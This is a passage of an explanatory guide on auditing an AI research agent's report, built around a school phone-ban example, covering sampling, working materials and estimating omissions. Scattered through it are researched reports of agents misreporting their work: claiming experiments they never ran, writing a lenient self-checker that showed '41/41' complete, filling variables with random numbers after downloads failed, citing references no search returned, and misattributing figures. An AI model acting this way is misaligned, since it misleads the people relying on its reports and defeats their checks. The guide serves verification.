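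Doubt from a separate AI fact-checker is a better-tested sign that a claim is wrong. *DeepFact*'s checker, running on GPT-4.1, rejected about 12% of the supported claims in the test set. The published scores imply that it caught roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones. If it did as well on the phone-ban report, it would flag four or five of the six wrong claims, along with about 13 correct ones. The board would see most of the errors by reading those 18 or so claims, whereas 20 claims picked at random would contain one error on average.

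That estimate may be generous. "Unsupported" in this study includes claims with inconclusive evidence, and the students had decided on the correct answers partly by reviewing versions of the same checker's work. Checking cost $1.16 per claim, or about $140 for the report. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell from 83% to 76%.

### Why some checks should stay random

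The board can't use a targeted sample to estimate how many errors the rest of the report contains. Excluding planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in *DeepFact*'s test set were unsupported, but the researchers had favoured important and doubtful claims, so the rate across whole reports could be much lower. The PCAOB had the same problem when it inspected audit firms, because it mainly chose audits that looked risky. CFO, a business publication, reported that the PCAOB was introducing random selection to get a more accurate picture of overall audit quality. According to Whitehouse (2015), James Doty, the PCAOB's chairman at the time, asked whether randomisation would help show how widespread the deficiencies were.

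Random checks can also reveal errors where the board doesn't expect them. If it checks only numbers because it thinks they are risky, it won't discover that the agent is worse at describing laws. For a similar reason, PCAOB's *AS 2301* tells auditors to make part of their work unpredictable, for example by testing items that their usual criteria would exclude or arriving unannounced.

Hiding which claims will be checked won't deter an agent, but it can keep the sample representative. If the board says in its request that it will check every figure, the agent may take more care over figures than over everything else, and the board can then infer little about the other claims from the figures' accuracy. The board can ask for care throughout without saying what it will check. After the report arrives, it can number the claims and pick some with a random number generator. It should not let the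 agent suggest which claims to check, given how Relotius steered Der Spiegel's fact-checkers towards trivial points. If the agent revises the report, the board should draw new claims, because the agent may have corrected only the ones the board complained about.

Ten random checks reveal little about one report, but the results can be pooled across reports from the same agent. If the board checks ten random claims in each of ten reports and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the agent's average error rate below 3%. That record is much less relevant to a new version of the agent or a different kind of question.

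### What one error implies, and when to stop

If the board corrects only the errors it finds in a spot-check, most of the errors will remain. If 6 of the 120 claims are wrong and the board checks 20 at random, it will on average correct one and publish five.

Auditors have to project what they find onto the items they didn't examine. In PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects $60,000 for all 1,000. Suppose a report has 120 claims, and the board checks all 10 that the recommendation depends on and finds 2 wrong. It then checks 20 of the other 110 at random and finds 1 wrong. It should project 5.5 errors among the 110 and add the 2 it found among the 10, for a total of 7.5. The 2 errors among the 10 don't mean that 20% of the report is wrong, because the board didn't pick those claims at random. If the checker catches only half of the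 errors, the true total is probably about twice as high.

An agent may say that an error was a one-off. The audit standard from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, lets auditors accept that only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has shown that the error doesn't affect the remaining items. The board can check this by looking for the error's cause. If the agent misread a study, every claim that relies on the study is suspect. If it took a date from the wrong entry on a page, as may have happened with the Amazon inquiry, the other dates need checking.

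The cause also affects how much the board should trust the rest. The PCAOB says fraud ordinarily calls for broader consideration than an error does. An invented source or result also calls for a broader check, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. One report that *DeepFact* examined said that 75% of US participants in a trial called PILLAR preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the press release the report cited didn't mention it. After an invention like this, the board shouldn't trust any other finding in the report until someone has seen its source, whereas a rounding error suggests only that there may be more rounding errors.

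The board should decide before sampling when it will stop. Otherwise it may keep sampling until the results look acceptable. This table shows one possible rule for checking 20 claims chosen at random from 120. The third column gives the largest number of errors that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence, assuming the checker misses nothing.

| Errors found | Projected total | Could be as many as | Response |
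|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | Accept the unchecked claims, if a few errors would do little harm |
| 1 | 6 | 24 | Find the cause, check related claims and draw 20 more |
| 2 | 12 | 32 | Check every claim that the board intends to use |
| 3 or more | 18 or more | 39 or more | Reject the report |

Under this rule, a report with six wrong claims passes at the first step 33% of the time, or 59% of the time if the checker catches only half of the errors. Those rates may be acceptable for a background briefing. For a policy that affects every pupil in the district, the board could start with 47 checks, which lowers the 33% to 5%.

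Some sampled claims will be impossible to check, for example because the source is behind a paywall. The PCAOB's approach is to count such items as wrong and see whether the conclusion changes. If the board would still accept the report with one error in 20 sampled claims, it can leave the claim unchecked. Otherwise, it needs to buy the article or find the fact elsewhere.

If the five studies don't show what the agent says they show, the report's main argument fails, and the board should reject the recommendation even if the other 115 claims are correct. If the errors are numerous but minor, whether to reject the report depends on time, since finding and fixing them all may take longer than commissioning a new report and sampling that one.

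## What working materials should the agent hand over?

A spot check is slow mainly because the checker has to find the evidence before judging it. An agent can save the checker much of that search by handing over its working materials, meaning whatever it gathered or made while producing the report. These materials also reveal faults that the report alone doesn't show. AutoResearchEval's judge found more failures when it could open a run's files. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preparing Earth-science data for AI agents, cites a similar experiment in which an AI reviewer detected planted methodological flaws with 55% accuracy from a paper alone and 82% when it also had the logs and code.

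The school board should ask for six materials before the agent starts work.

| Material | Error it exposes | Quickest test |
|---|---|---|
| Search log | One-sided searching, or a search that failed unnoticed | Look for queries about harms or about bans that made no difference |
| Sources opened and rejected, with reasons | Inconvenient studies left out | Open two rejected studies and see whether the reason holds |
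| Verbatim passages, with page or section | A source that doesn't support the sentence | Search the source for the passage and read around it |
| Table of extracted data | A figure for the wrong pupils, year or outcome | Compare one row with its study |
| Code or spreadsheet behind each number | A wrong formula, or a result typed in by hand | Change one input and see whether the result moves |
| Record of choices | An unmentioned decision that shaped the result | Reverse one choice and recalculate |

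The search log should list every query with its date, the number of results and whether the search worked. In one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems, a software change broke the component that retrieved literature, and the system recorded each crash as an empty result. Users saw "no relevant documents found" until someone reviewed the logs and counted 28 identical errors. If the phone-ban agent reports that it found no studies of primary schools, the board needs to know that the search worked.

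The 60 citations show only the sources the agent kept. A list of rejected sources, with reasons, lets the board test whether the agent applied its rules evenly. If it cited small size to reject a 300-pupil study that found no benefit, it shouldn't have kept a 200-pupil study that found one. Verbatim passages from the sources save the most time per claim, since the checker can go straight to the right page of a long study.

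For each of the five studies in the average, the table of extracted data should give the pupils, the outcome, the unit, the effect and where in the study the effect is reported. The code or spreadsheet shows what the agent did with those figures. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins and drew a polished chart, with values within a few per cent of the reference. Its code left out a weighting for how much of each map cell was land. Nothing in the chart revealed the omission, and the program ran without an error message.

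The record of choices covers decisions such as which studies to average and how to weight them. Careful analysts can get different answers from the same data, so the board should know which decisions the agent made and which alternatives it considered.

### The average and the "read in full" note

In an invented example, the report gives the average effect of a ban as 0.08 standard deviations, a common unit for comparing test scores. The agent's spreadsheet lists five effects, 0.14, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02, which do average 0.08. When the board checks the spreadsheet against the studies, it finds that 0.14 is one study's effect on low-achieving pupils. The effect on all pupils in that study was 0.04, which lowers the average to 0.06.

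The record of choices shows that the agent gave every study equal weight, which produces an average effect of 0.06. If the study with the 0.02 effect covered 80% of the pupils and the other four covered 5% each, weighting by pupils would give 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × (0.04 + 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.06), or 0.03. Equal weighting isn't necessarily a mistake, but in this case it would double the effect. The board could discover this in a few minutes from the spreadsheet, but not from the report.

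The software's record of fetched pages is a better test of the claim "I read all 60 sources in full" if it also gives each page's address and the length of the text returned. Suppose 9 of the 60 fetches returned an error and 14 stopped partway through the text. The agent then received at most 37 complete sources, so the claim is false. The quickest test is to find the shortest text returned and compare its last sentence with the last sentence on the page.

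The board should count how many different addresses the agent fetched rather than how many fetches it made. One agent that Kuznetsov and colleagues audited retrieved the same temperature data five times and calculated nothing from it. In one run, 35% of the tool calls were duplicates or identical retries of a failed call.

Many products don't provide such a record. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct the research steps of five commercial agents from the web pages where the products displayed their progress. If the board can't get a record, it should give the statement no weight.

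### Which steps can be run again?

Anyone can repeat arithmetic or a saved query on a fixed collection, such as a search for "primary" in the 60 pages the agent saved, and get exactly the same answer. Repeating a web search gives only roughly the same results, because pages and rankings change. A judgement that a study is relevant can't be rerun, because asking again produces a new judgement. The board can only compare the agent's judgement with its stated reason and decide for itself whether the study is relevant.

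A language model may also give different answers to the same request, even at settings meant to prevent this. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore recommend that users ask for code, data and software versions that reproduce the result within a stated tolerance, rather than expect the agent to repeat itself exactly. They add that a faithful rerun also reproduces any bugs. The phone-ban spreadsheet, for example, would still contain the wrong figure and give 0.08 every time.

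Systematic reviews, which try to find all the research on a question, offer a good model for recording searches. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) sets out a 16-item checklist for reporting these searches. Reviewers should name each database and the platform used to search it, paste in every search exactly as they ran it, justify any limits, and give the date and the number of records found. For web searches, they should say how many results they looked at and whether they tried to avoid personalised results, for example by using a private browser window. They should also report methods that nobody can repeat exactly, such as a database's "related articles" feature.

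An entry in the phone-ban log might read "ERIC, through EBSCOhost, 1 December 2026; smartphone* AND ban* AND school*; 2010 onwards; 212 records." The board can check the entry quickly by running the search again with the same date limits, which should return nearly the same number of records. As Rethlefsen and colleagues point out, a very different number suggests an error in the reported search or a major change to the database.

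Human reviewers often fall short of this standard. *Reproducibility of Search Strategies Is Poor in Systematic Reviews* (2016) examined 272 reviews in medical journals. Only 22% gave at least one search that a reader could repeat, and 13% did so for every database. *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter test to 100 reviews, requiring six checklist items and a rerun within 10% of the original number of results. An agent's software can record every query automatically, so the board can reasonably ask for a better log than most published reviews contain.

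Repeating the whole research task is a poor way to check the log. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times through its programming interface. They then compared every pair of reports. In the median pair, just over 1% of the web addresses cited by either report were cited by both. At that rate, two reports with 79 citations each, the median number, would share about two. The reports agreed more on the organisations, products and other names they mentioned, with a median overlap of 12%.

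This was one system and one question, and different addresses can lead to the same evidence. Still, if the board reran its question and got 60 different sources, that alone would not mean the first 60 were wrong.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, provides the best evidence on what an agent's files reveal. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, producing 135 papers with the code and logs behind them. An AI judge running on GPT-6 Astra found that 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done.

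A single failed criterion was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none. The result also depends on the judge. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6 of the same 30.

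Alfaqeeh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the agents had invented their unsupported numbers. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand, comparing each with the agent's result files. They traced 158 to the right result, and another 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than findings. Of the remaining 53, which were unsupported, 47 had values that appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 appeared nowhere. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

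| What the paper reported | What the number was | What this might look like in the phone-ban report |
|---|---|---|
| The error of the agent's new method | A standard deviation from a different test | A margin of error given as the effect of a ban |
| The accuracy of the new method | The accuracy of the method it was compared with | Results from schools without a ban given as results from schools with one |
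| An average over three runs | The result of one run | One school's result given as the average for all |
| A 1.57-fold increase in computing operations | A step that took 1.57 seconds | The share of pupils who own phones given as a rise in results |

An automatic search of the files for the reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims, because the files contained so many numbers. In one paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in its files. The closest match was a setting the agent had chosen for training a model. A board that searches a 40-page study for "6%" could also accept an unsupported figure, and a search for "February 2024" would have accepted the wrong date for the Amazon inquiry.

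Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words near the number in the paper with the words in the label and file name of a matching result. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(distinct words in total × distinct words from the paper). If the paper has six words, the result has five and they share three, there are eight distinct words in total and the score is 3 / √(8 × 6), or 0.43. To certify a claim, the checker requires a score of at least 0.12. To guard against chance matches, it also tries ten slightly different values, and the real one must score higher than all of them.

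One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a match score of 0.38, and certified the claim. The best match for 0.1000 scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. Across the whole sample, human labels confirmed 78 of the 85 claims that the checker certified, or 92%. It achieves this accuracy by certifying few claims, only 23% in the papers that the team had set aside for the final test.

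All of these papers were in computational science, and the two people who labelled the claims belonged to the research team. The balance may be different in reports based on reading. Zhan and colleagues checked claims against every page an agent had retrieved as well as the page it cited. Depending on the agent, between a third and two-thirds of the ungrounded claims had support on an uncited page the agent had retrieved, and they found no support for the rest in anything it had retrieved. They had chosen questions that tend to provoke errors, but their method shows why the board should ask for all the pages the agent opened, since a figure missing from the cited study might be on one of the others.

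Agents could avoid most cases of taking a number from the wrong source by inserting values directly from their result files, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend. In the phone-ban report, the agent would link each number in the text to a labelled cell in the spreadsheet.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

In the final test, 57% of the claims that the checker did not certify were traceable. If it behaved the same way on a report with 100 numbers, it would certify 23 and leave 77 uncertified, of which about 44 would be traceable. A board that deleted all 77 would lose more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

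Most of the missed claims were hard to match for ordinary reasons. Some sentences contained several numbers, so the surrounding words didn't closely fit any one of them. Some files held large grids of similar results, where neighbouring values matched equally well. Sometimes a line in a log matched the sentence better than the correct result did.

A language model can help sort what remains. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same extracts the human annotators had seen, and it accepted 95% of the traceable claims. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among claims not used in tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable. The board can let a program confirm what it can, use a model to decide what to look at next, and have a person judge the claims that matter.

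In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort claims into supported, drifted and unverifiable, which separates contrary evidence from missing evidence. A claim has drifted if the records show that it doesn't match its source, code or experiment. In one test, they examined 16 claims by an agent called InternAgent-1.5 about how it had built its method, and found all 16 unverifiable rather than drifted. For their own system, Xcientist, records confirmed 47 of 49 such claims. Xcientist's advantage over the three comparison systems came mostly from better record-keeping, which left fewer claims unverifiable, rather than from fewer proven errors.

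If the phone-ban report gives a different figure from the study's 0.04, the board should correct it. If the agent just didn't supply a page number for a claim, the board can look for the source, or leave the claim out if nothing depends on it.

### References that no search had returned

Kuznetsov and colleagues audited a session in which an agent reviewed scientific literature and cited 21 DOIs, the permanent codes that identify publications. Seven had not appeared in any of the agent's search results. Some were garbled in the way that happens when a model reproduces a code from memory.

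The incident suggests a simple check, which the team now applies to every DOI its agents produce. The board can list the report's 60 citations in one column and every address from the search log in another, then look for citations missing from the log. Some agents, including the one Pykälä and Kaski tested, give citations as redirect links, so a program has to follow each link to its final address before the board compares the columns.

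Looking up a reference in a bibliographic database shows only that the publication exists. Comparing the reference with the log also catches a real study that the agent cited without finding it during the run. Such a study may still support the claim, so its absence from the log is a reason to open the study before deciding. A match proves little by itself, since the agent may never have opened the page. The case is a single session from a catalogue of 28 incidents, which the team compiled to illustrate failures, not to measure how often they occur.

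### Linking each claim to its evidence

The six materials are much more useful if the agent connects them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary logs record which searches an agent ran and which papers it retrieved, but not which passage supports which claim. A reader with the full log of the phone-ban run would still have to work out where the claim "teachers generally welcome bans" came from.

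One proposed standard for "claim-level auditability" has four measures. Provenance coverage is how many claims have a link to evidence, and provenance soundness is whether that evidence supports them. Contradiction transparency is whether the report shows where sources conflict. Audit effort is how much work checking takes. Under the proposal, agents would build and test these links while writing, rather than after publication. It remains to be seen how well the four measures would identify reports that people can trust.

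The board can get much of the benefit by having the agent put its source notes in one sheet, with a row for each of the 120 claims. Each row would list the source, the passage, the page and any spreadsheet cell, whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, and any source that contradicts the claim. If 102 rows have a passage, coverage is 85%. If the board checks 20 of those rows at random and finds that 17 passages support their claims, soundness in the sample is also 85%. The board can measure audit effort by timing the 20 checks.

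### When the materials don't help

Too many files can make work as hard to check as no files at all. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to run their checker on all 135 papers but could not complete it for 33. Sixteen took up too much storage, 15 had result files so large that the checker ran out of time, and two failed for other reasons. The board shouldn't accept a folder of 60 saved pages and a long log in place of the sheet that links the pages to the claims.

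A record can also be accurate but omit the context needed to understand it. In one climate analysis, an agent lost access to a high-resolution model, used another version and logged the change correctly. But the new set of models no longer represented what the original set had, and someone noticed this only when reviewing the logs afterwards. The phone-ban agent might note that it had replaced an unavailable study with another by the same researchers. The board would also need to know that the original covered primary schools and the replacement covered secondary schools.

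The hardest problem is that the agent writes some of the materials itself. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of model at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that every experiment had run, but it took the list of experiments from that program instead of the plan, so the checker showed "41/41" complete although four planned experiments were missing. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. The board should therefore write the list of required items from its own request rather than accept one the agent drew up during the run.

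Even a table of data may be made up. After downloads failed, some of Kuznetsov and colleagues' agents put random numbers in variables named as if they held climate-model output. To check for this, the board can trace a few rows of the phone-ban table to pages that the software saved. The software can record searches and fetches automatically, but the record of choices and the reasons for rejecting a study will always be the agent's own account.

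The timing of that account matters too. Lee and colleagues' instructions could require, for example, a plan time-stamped before the evaluation, or a record of attempted work. Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records. The board can have the agent submit its plan before the first search, including how it will choose and weight studies, and the board can keep a copy. If the final report uses a different method, the board can ask whether the agent changed methods before or after seeing the results.

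## What has the report left out?

Every check so far starts from something the agent wrote or kept, such as a sentence, a citation or a row in a spreadsheet. A study the agent never found appears in none of these, so the school board won't find it however many claims it samples. To find an omission in the phone-ban report, the board has to compare it with something outside the report, such as another search, a specialist's list or a published review.

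| What is missing | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | The report averages five studies of test scores, but eight exist | The reference list of a recent review |
| Counter-evidence | It cites a study that found gains and omits a larger one that found none | A new search for evidence that bans make no difference |
| Subtopics | It covers exam results but not bullying or the cost of enforcement | A list of questions written before reading the report |
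| Limits of the search | The agent searched only free pages in English and didn't mention it | The search log, and a direct question to the agent |

Missing studies do the least harm if they are a random mix, because they make the answer less certain without biasing it. Leaving out counter-evidence biases the answer.

### How much do AI searches miss?

Researchers usually measure what a report has left out by giving an AI tool a question that experts have already collected studies on, then calculating the share of those studies the tool finds. This share is called recall, or sensitivity in medical research.

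In May 2025, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4.1's deep research tool to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for recent work on AI in dental implants (*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, 2025). Two researchers did the same search by hand and kept 23 studies. The tool reported 13 studies. Two of them didn't exist and the other 11 were among the 23, so the tool found 47.8% of the studies the researchers had kept. It took 19 minutes, while the researchers took 13 and 15 hours.

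The studies the tool missed were concentrated in a few subtopics. It overlooked several on recognising implants in X-rays and on predicting whether an implant would fuse with the bone, but none on when an implant can bear weight immediately. Its report could therefore cover one subtopic well and another poorly, with nothing to warn the reader. The comparison is slightly unfair because it treats the manual search as complete, so the tool could get no credit for a good study that both researchers had missed.

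In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) allowed for that possibility. In February and March 2025, they gave Elicit Pro, a commercial AI research assistant, the research questions from four recent reviews, two of them by Golder. They then asked the reviews' authors whether any of the extra studies it found should have been included.

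| Review | Studies in the review | Elicit included | Elicit found but rejected | Elicit never found | Eligible studies only Elicit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 14 | 11 | 31 | 2 |
| Cost-effectiveness of promoting exercise | 50 | 12 | 11 | 27 | 1 |
| Drugs used in fertility treatment | 48 | 32 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 12 | 8 | 21 | 4 |

With the extra studies included, Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% to 69.2%. The original searches averaged 94.5% but returned far more irrelevant papers.

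Elicit lost studies at two stages. It first picks the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant, and this left out 91 of the reviews' studies. It then screens the 500 against a set of criteria, which removed another 34. One of these met every criterion but scored 4.8, and the cut-off was above 4.8. Gaps in the database Elicit searches explain few of the 91 omissions, because 76 of those studies were in it, and 51 of the 76 were free to read. Users can edit the screening criteria, but this doesn't change which 500 papers Elicit screens.

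Later tests of other agents also found low recall. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of language model research. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers that the surveys cited. In a re-test, three newer agents found at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered the share that were relevant. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, August 2026) reported that most research agents failed to reproduce a known set of physiology papers, either missing or inventing references.

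*ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark from October, helps explain where agents lose papers. The search tool's first 100 results contained 70% of the papers the agents were meant to find, and the agents found almost none of the rest by searching further. They also dropped many good papers that the tool had found. In one search, the agents' follow-up queries narrowed to a subtopic and missed target papers that the tool had ranked in its top 30. So an agent may search for longer without searching more widely.

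### Human reviewers miss studies too

Low recall is partly due to the list of papers that researchers measure the agent against. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out that authors cite some papers for reasons other than their topic, for example to credit a piece of software. Readers lose nothing when an agent leaves those out. Published reviews also miss eligible studies, including 11 that only Elicit found.

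In July 2026, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues published *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which tested ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed on four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. The tests ran between August 2025 and January 2026 and used the free versions of the AI tools. The researchers also chose the best published review on each question. The four reviews had 59 references, and 26 of these did not appear in any of the five tools' results. However, the researchers took only the top ten results from each query, so longer lists might have contained some of the 26.

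In a second test, they told ChatGPT-5 how many clinical studies each review contained and asked it to find that many. Of the 59 references it gave, 25 matched studies in the reviews. Three specialists rated all the papers without knowing which search had found them.

| | Number | Rated relevant | Among the key references |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both the reviews and ChatGPT-5's lists | 25 | 24 | 12 |
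| Only in the reviews | 34 | 18 | 7 |
| Only in ChatGPT-5's lists | 34 | 12 | 7 |

The reviews missed as many key references as ChatGPT-5 did. But ChatGPT-5 also invented ten references, all after the eleventh entry in a list, so asking for a longer list can add fake studies as well as real ones. Rewording the question did not significantly change any tool's results in the main test, which suggests the board won't find many missing studies by rephrasing its request.

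Expert searchers also need more than one method. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* examined nine medical reviews and found that searches of the two main databases had returned 256 of the 302 papers the reviews included, or 85%. The reviewers found the other 46 elsewhere.

### How a search loses the counter-evidence

An agent chooses its next query partly based on what it has just read. If the first pages support phone bans, it may search for more of the same and stop before it reaches the studies that found no benefit. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this effect by giving every available document a score between −1 (strongly against a claim) and 1 (strongly for it). They then compared the average score of all the documents with the average score of those the agent had read.

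Suppose there are 20 studies of phone bans, of which 8 favour bans (+1 each) and 12 don't (−1 each). The overall average is (8 − 12)/20, or −0.2. If the agent reads four favourable studies and one unfavourable one, its average is (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. It could describe and cite all five accurately and still give the board the wrong impression.

Xiao and colleagues gave a public research agent 36 debatable claims and a fixed collection of documents on each. They ran every search twice, once with the supporting documents ranked first and once with the opposing ones first. After the agent had read two documents, its average differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, the documents it had read leaned in a different direction from the whole collection. Both searches in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 64% of pairs.

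These orders were deliberately extreme, and two documents is a very short search, so the effect in an ordinary report is probably smaller. Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction that more than halved the error in these runs. It predicts a score for each unread document and gives extra weight to evidence from documents the agent was unlikely to choose. But it requires a list of every candidate document and the probability that the agent would pick each one, and the board has neither.

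An early stop is one possible reason so many answers in *DeepTRACE* covered only one side of a debate. The board can't detect an early stop from the report alone, because a one-sided set of studies looks the same whether the agent ignored the other side or there isn't one.

### Ten reports on one question

If an agent's search were nearly complete, running it again would turn up little new. Pykälä and Kaski also tested this with their ten reports on one cybersecurity question, by counting how many different names had appeared after one report, after two, and so on up to ten. Any two of the reports typically shared about one name in eight and almost no links.

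For most kinds of name, the count was still rising in almost a straight line at the tenth report, rather than leveling off as it would if later reports mostly repeated names from a limited stock. The exceptions were hacker groups and the countries and other political actors involved, which are relatively few and well known. The reports had hardly any security products or attack techniques in common. If phone bans follow the same pattern, every run will mention the national guidelines, but each will find a different handful of local studies.

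The experiment couldn't show whether the variation came from the agent finding different pages each time or picking different details from the same pages.

### Estimating what every search missed

The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how much both of them missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish caught are marked, then about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake has around 500 fish.

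For two searches, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the number of items that each one finds and *m* the number that both find. The first search found a share *m*/*n*₂ of the second search's items. If it found the same share of all *N* items that exist, then *n*₁/*N* = *m*/*n*₂, and so

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In Pykälä and Kaski's experiment, the median report mentioned 162 different names. With an overlap of 12%, two such reports share about 35 of the 289 names that appear in either. The formula gives 162 × 162 / 35, or about 750 names that could be mentioned.

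That figure is much too low. If there were 750 names, all equally likely to appear, the tenth report would add only about 18 new ones, and the count would clearly have been levelling off. The formula assumes that finding a name in one report makes it no more likely to turn up in the other, but well-known names tend to turn up in both. Suppose 50 famous names each have an 80% chance of appearing in a report and 12,000 obscure ones each have a 1% chance. The average report then mentions 160 names, and two reports share about 33. The formula gives a total of about 770, but the true total is 12,050. The tenth report would still add about 110 new names, which is much closer to the steady rise the researchers saw.

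Two runs of the same agent are especially likely to miss the same things, because they use the same model and search engine. This makes the estimate of *N* too low. But if a program counts two spellings of a company's name as different companies, *m* is too small and the estimate of *N* is too high.

The estimate can help measure omissions only if the board first decides what belongs in the report, such as every study that compares test scores before and after a phone ban, and counts nothing else. Otherwise, even a correct total is only the number of names the report could mention, and a useful report doesn't need to name thousands of products.

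Medical researchers have used the method in this way since at least the 1990s. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) describes a search for clinical trials published in one diabetes journal over nearly 11 years. The researchers searched a database and, separately, the journal itself by hand. From the overlap, they estimated that there were 160 trials, including two that neither search had found (95% confidence interval for the number missed, 0 to 6). They warned that the method underestimates the total when an article found by one search is more likely to be found by the other.

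Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) applied capture-mark-recapture to a review that used four databases and estimated that 49 articles deserved a full reading. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* estimated that a review of 40 articles on measuring the quality of trauma care had missed three (interval 0 to 6). Both teams could be this precise because they counted only articles that met their criteria.

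The cardiology counts show how the board could use the method. The reviews contained 24 + 18 = 42 relevant studies and ChatGPT-5's lists contained 24 + 12 = 36, with 24 in both. That gives an estimated total of *N* = 42 × 36 / 24 = 63. Together they found 54, so about nine relevant studies are probably missing from both. For small numbers, Spoor and colleagues recommend Chapman's version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which also gives about 63. The 95% interval runs from 54 to about 72, so between 0 and about 18 studies could be missing. A human review and an AI search probably share fewer mistakes than two AI searches would, but both find famous trials more easily than obscure ones, so nine is more likely to be too low than too high.

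### Four tests for omissions

The easiest test is to check for items the report ought to contain. Before opening the phone-ban report, the board could ask an education researcher for ten important studies, or take them from a recent review. If the report cites six, the agent's recall is roughly 60%. If it cites all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of the relevant studies, by the same calculation as for a clean spot check. Actual recall may be lower than these estimates, because the studies people remember tend to be the easiest to find.

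The agent shouldn't see the list in advance. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, a survey of marine research, listed 30 important articles and adjusted its search terms to find as many of them as possible. The final search found 29, or 97%. That was a sensible way to improve the search, but it makes the figure a less reliable guide to how well the search finds articles that weren't on the list. A board that wants to both improve the search and test it can give the agent five studies as examples and keep the other five for the test.

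The same approach works for subtopics. Each board member can list the questions the report needs to answer, such as whether bans work in primary schools and how teachers enforce them. If the report doesn't answer a question, the board should ask whether the agent searched for an answer.

A second test is to follow citations from the studies the report already uses, by reading their reference lists and using an academic search engine to find later papers that cite them. A paper that appears in several of these lists but not in the report is worth checking. *BibliZap*, a tool that automates this over several levels of citations, raised average sensitivity (the share of relevant articles found) across 66 medical reviews from 75% with PubMed alone to 91%. The median number of articles to screen rose from 1,889 to 2,388. Screening everything the tool returned raised sensitivity to 97%, with a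 median of 8,422 articles to screen.

Citations don't connect every relevant paper. *GUEST* (2026) looked for guidance on using AI in literature reviews and selected six papers, none of which cited another, so following citations directly from one would not have led to the rest. New studies and studies from another field are the most likely to be missed this way, and the board can look for them with a few extra searches that use different words. *Modular literature review*, which describes a method for reviewing health research, ran 29 extra searches to test its own work. They returned 25 records, of which it had probably missed only four.

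Counter-evidence needs a separate search. The board can open a new conversation, so that the first report doesn't influence the agent, and ask for the best studies that found no effect or a harmful one. An agent asked for opposing studies will usually produce some, so their existence proves little. The board should check whether each one meets the report's standards for the studies it cited. A 5,000-pupil study that found no benefit is an important omission if it meets those standards and the report doesn't mention it.

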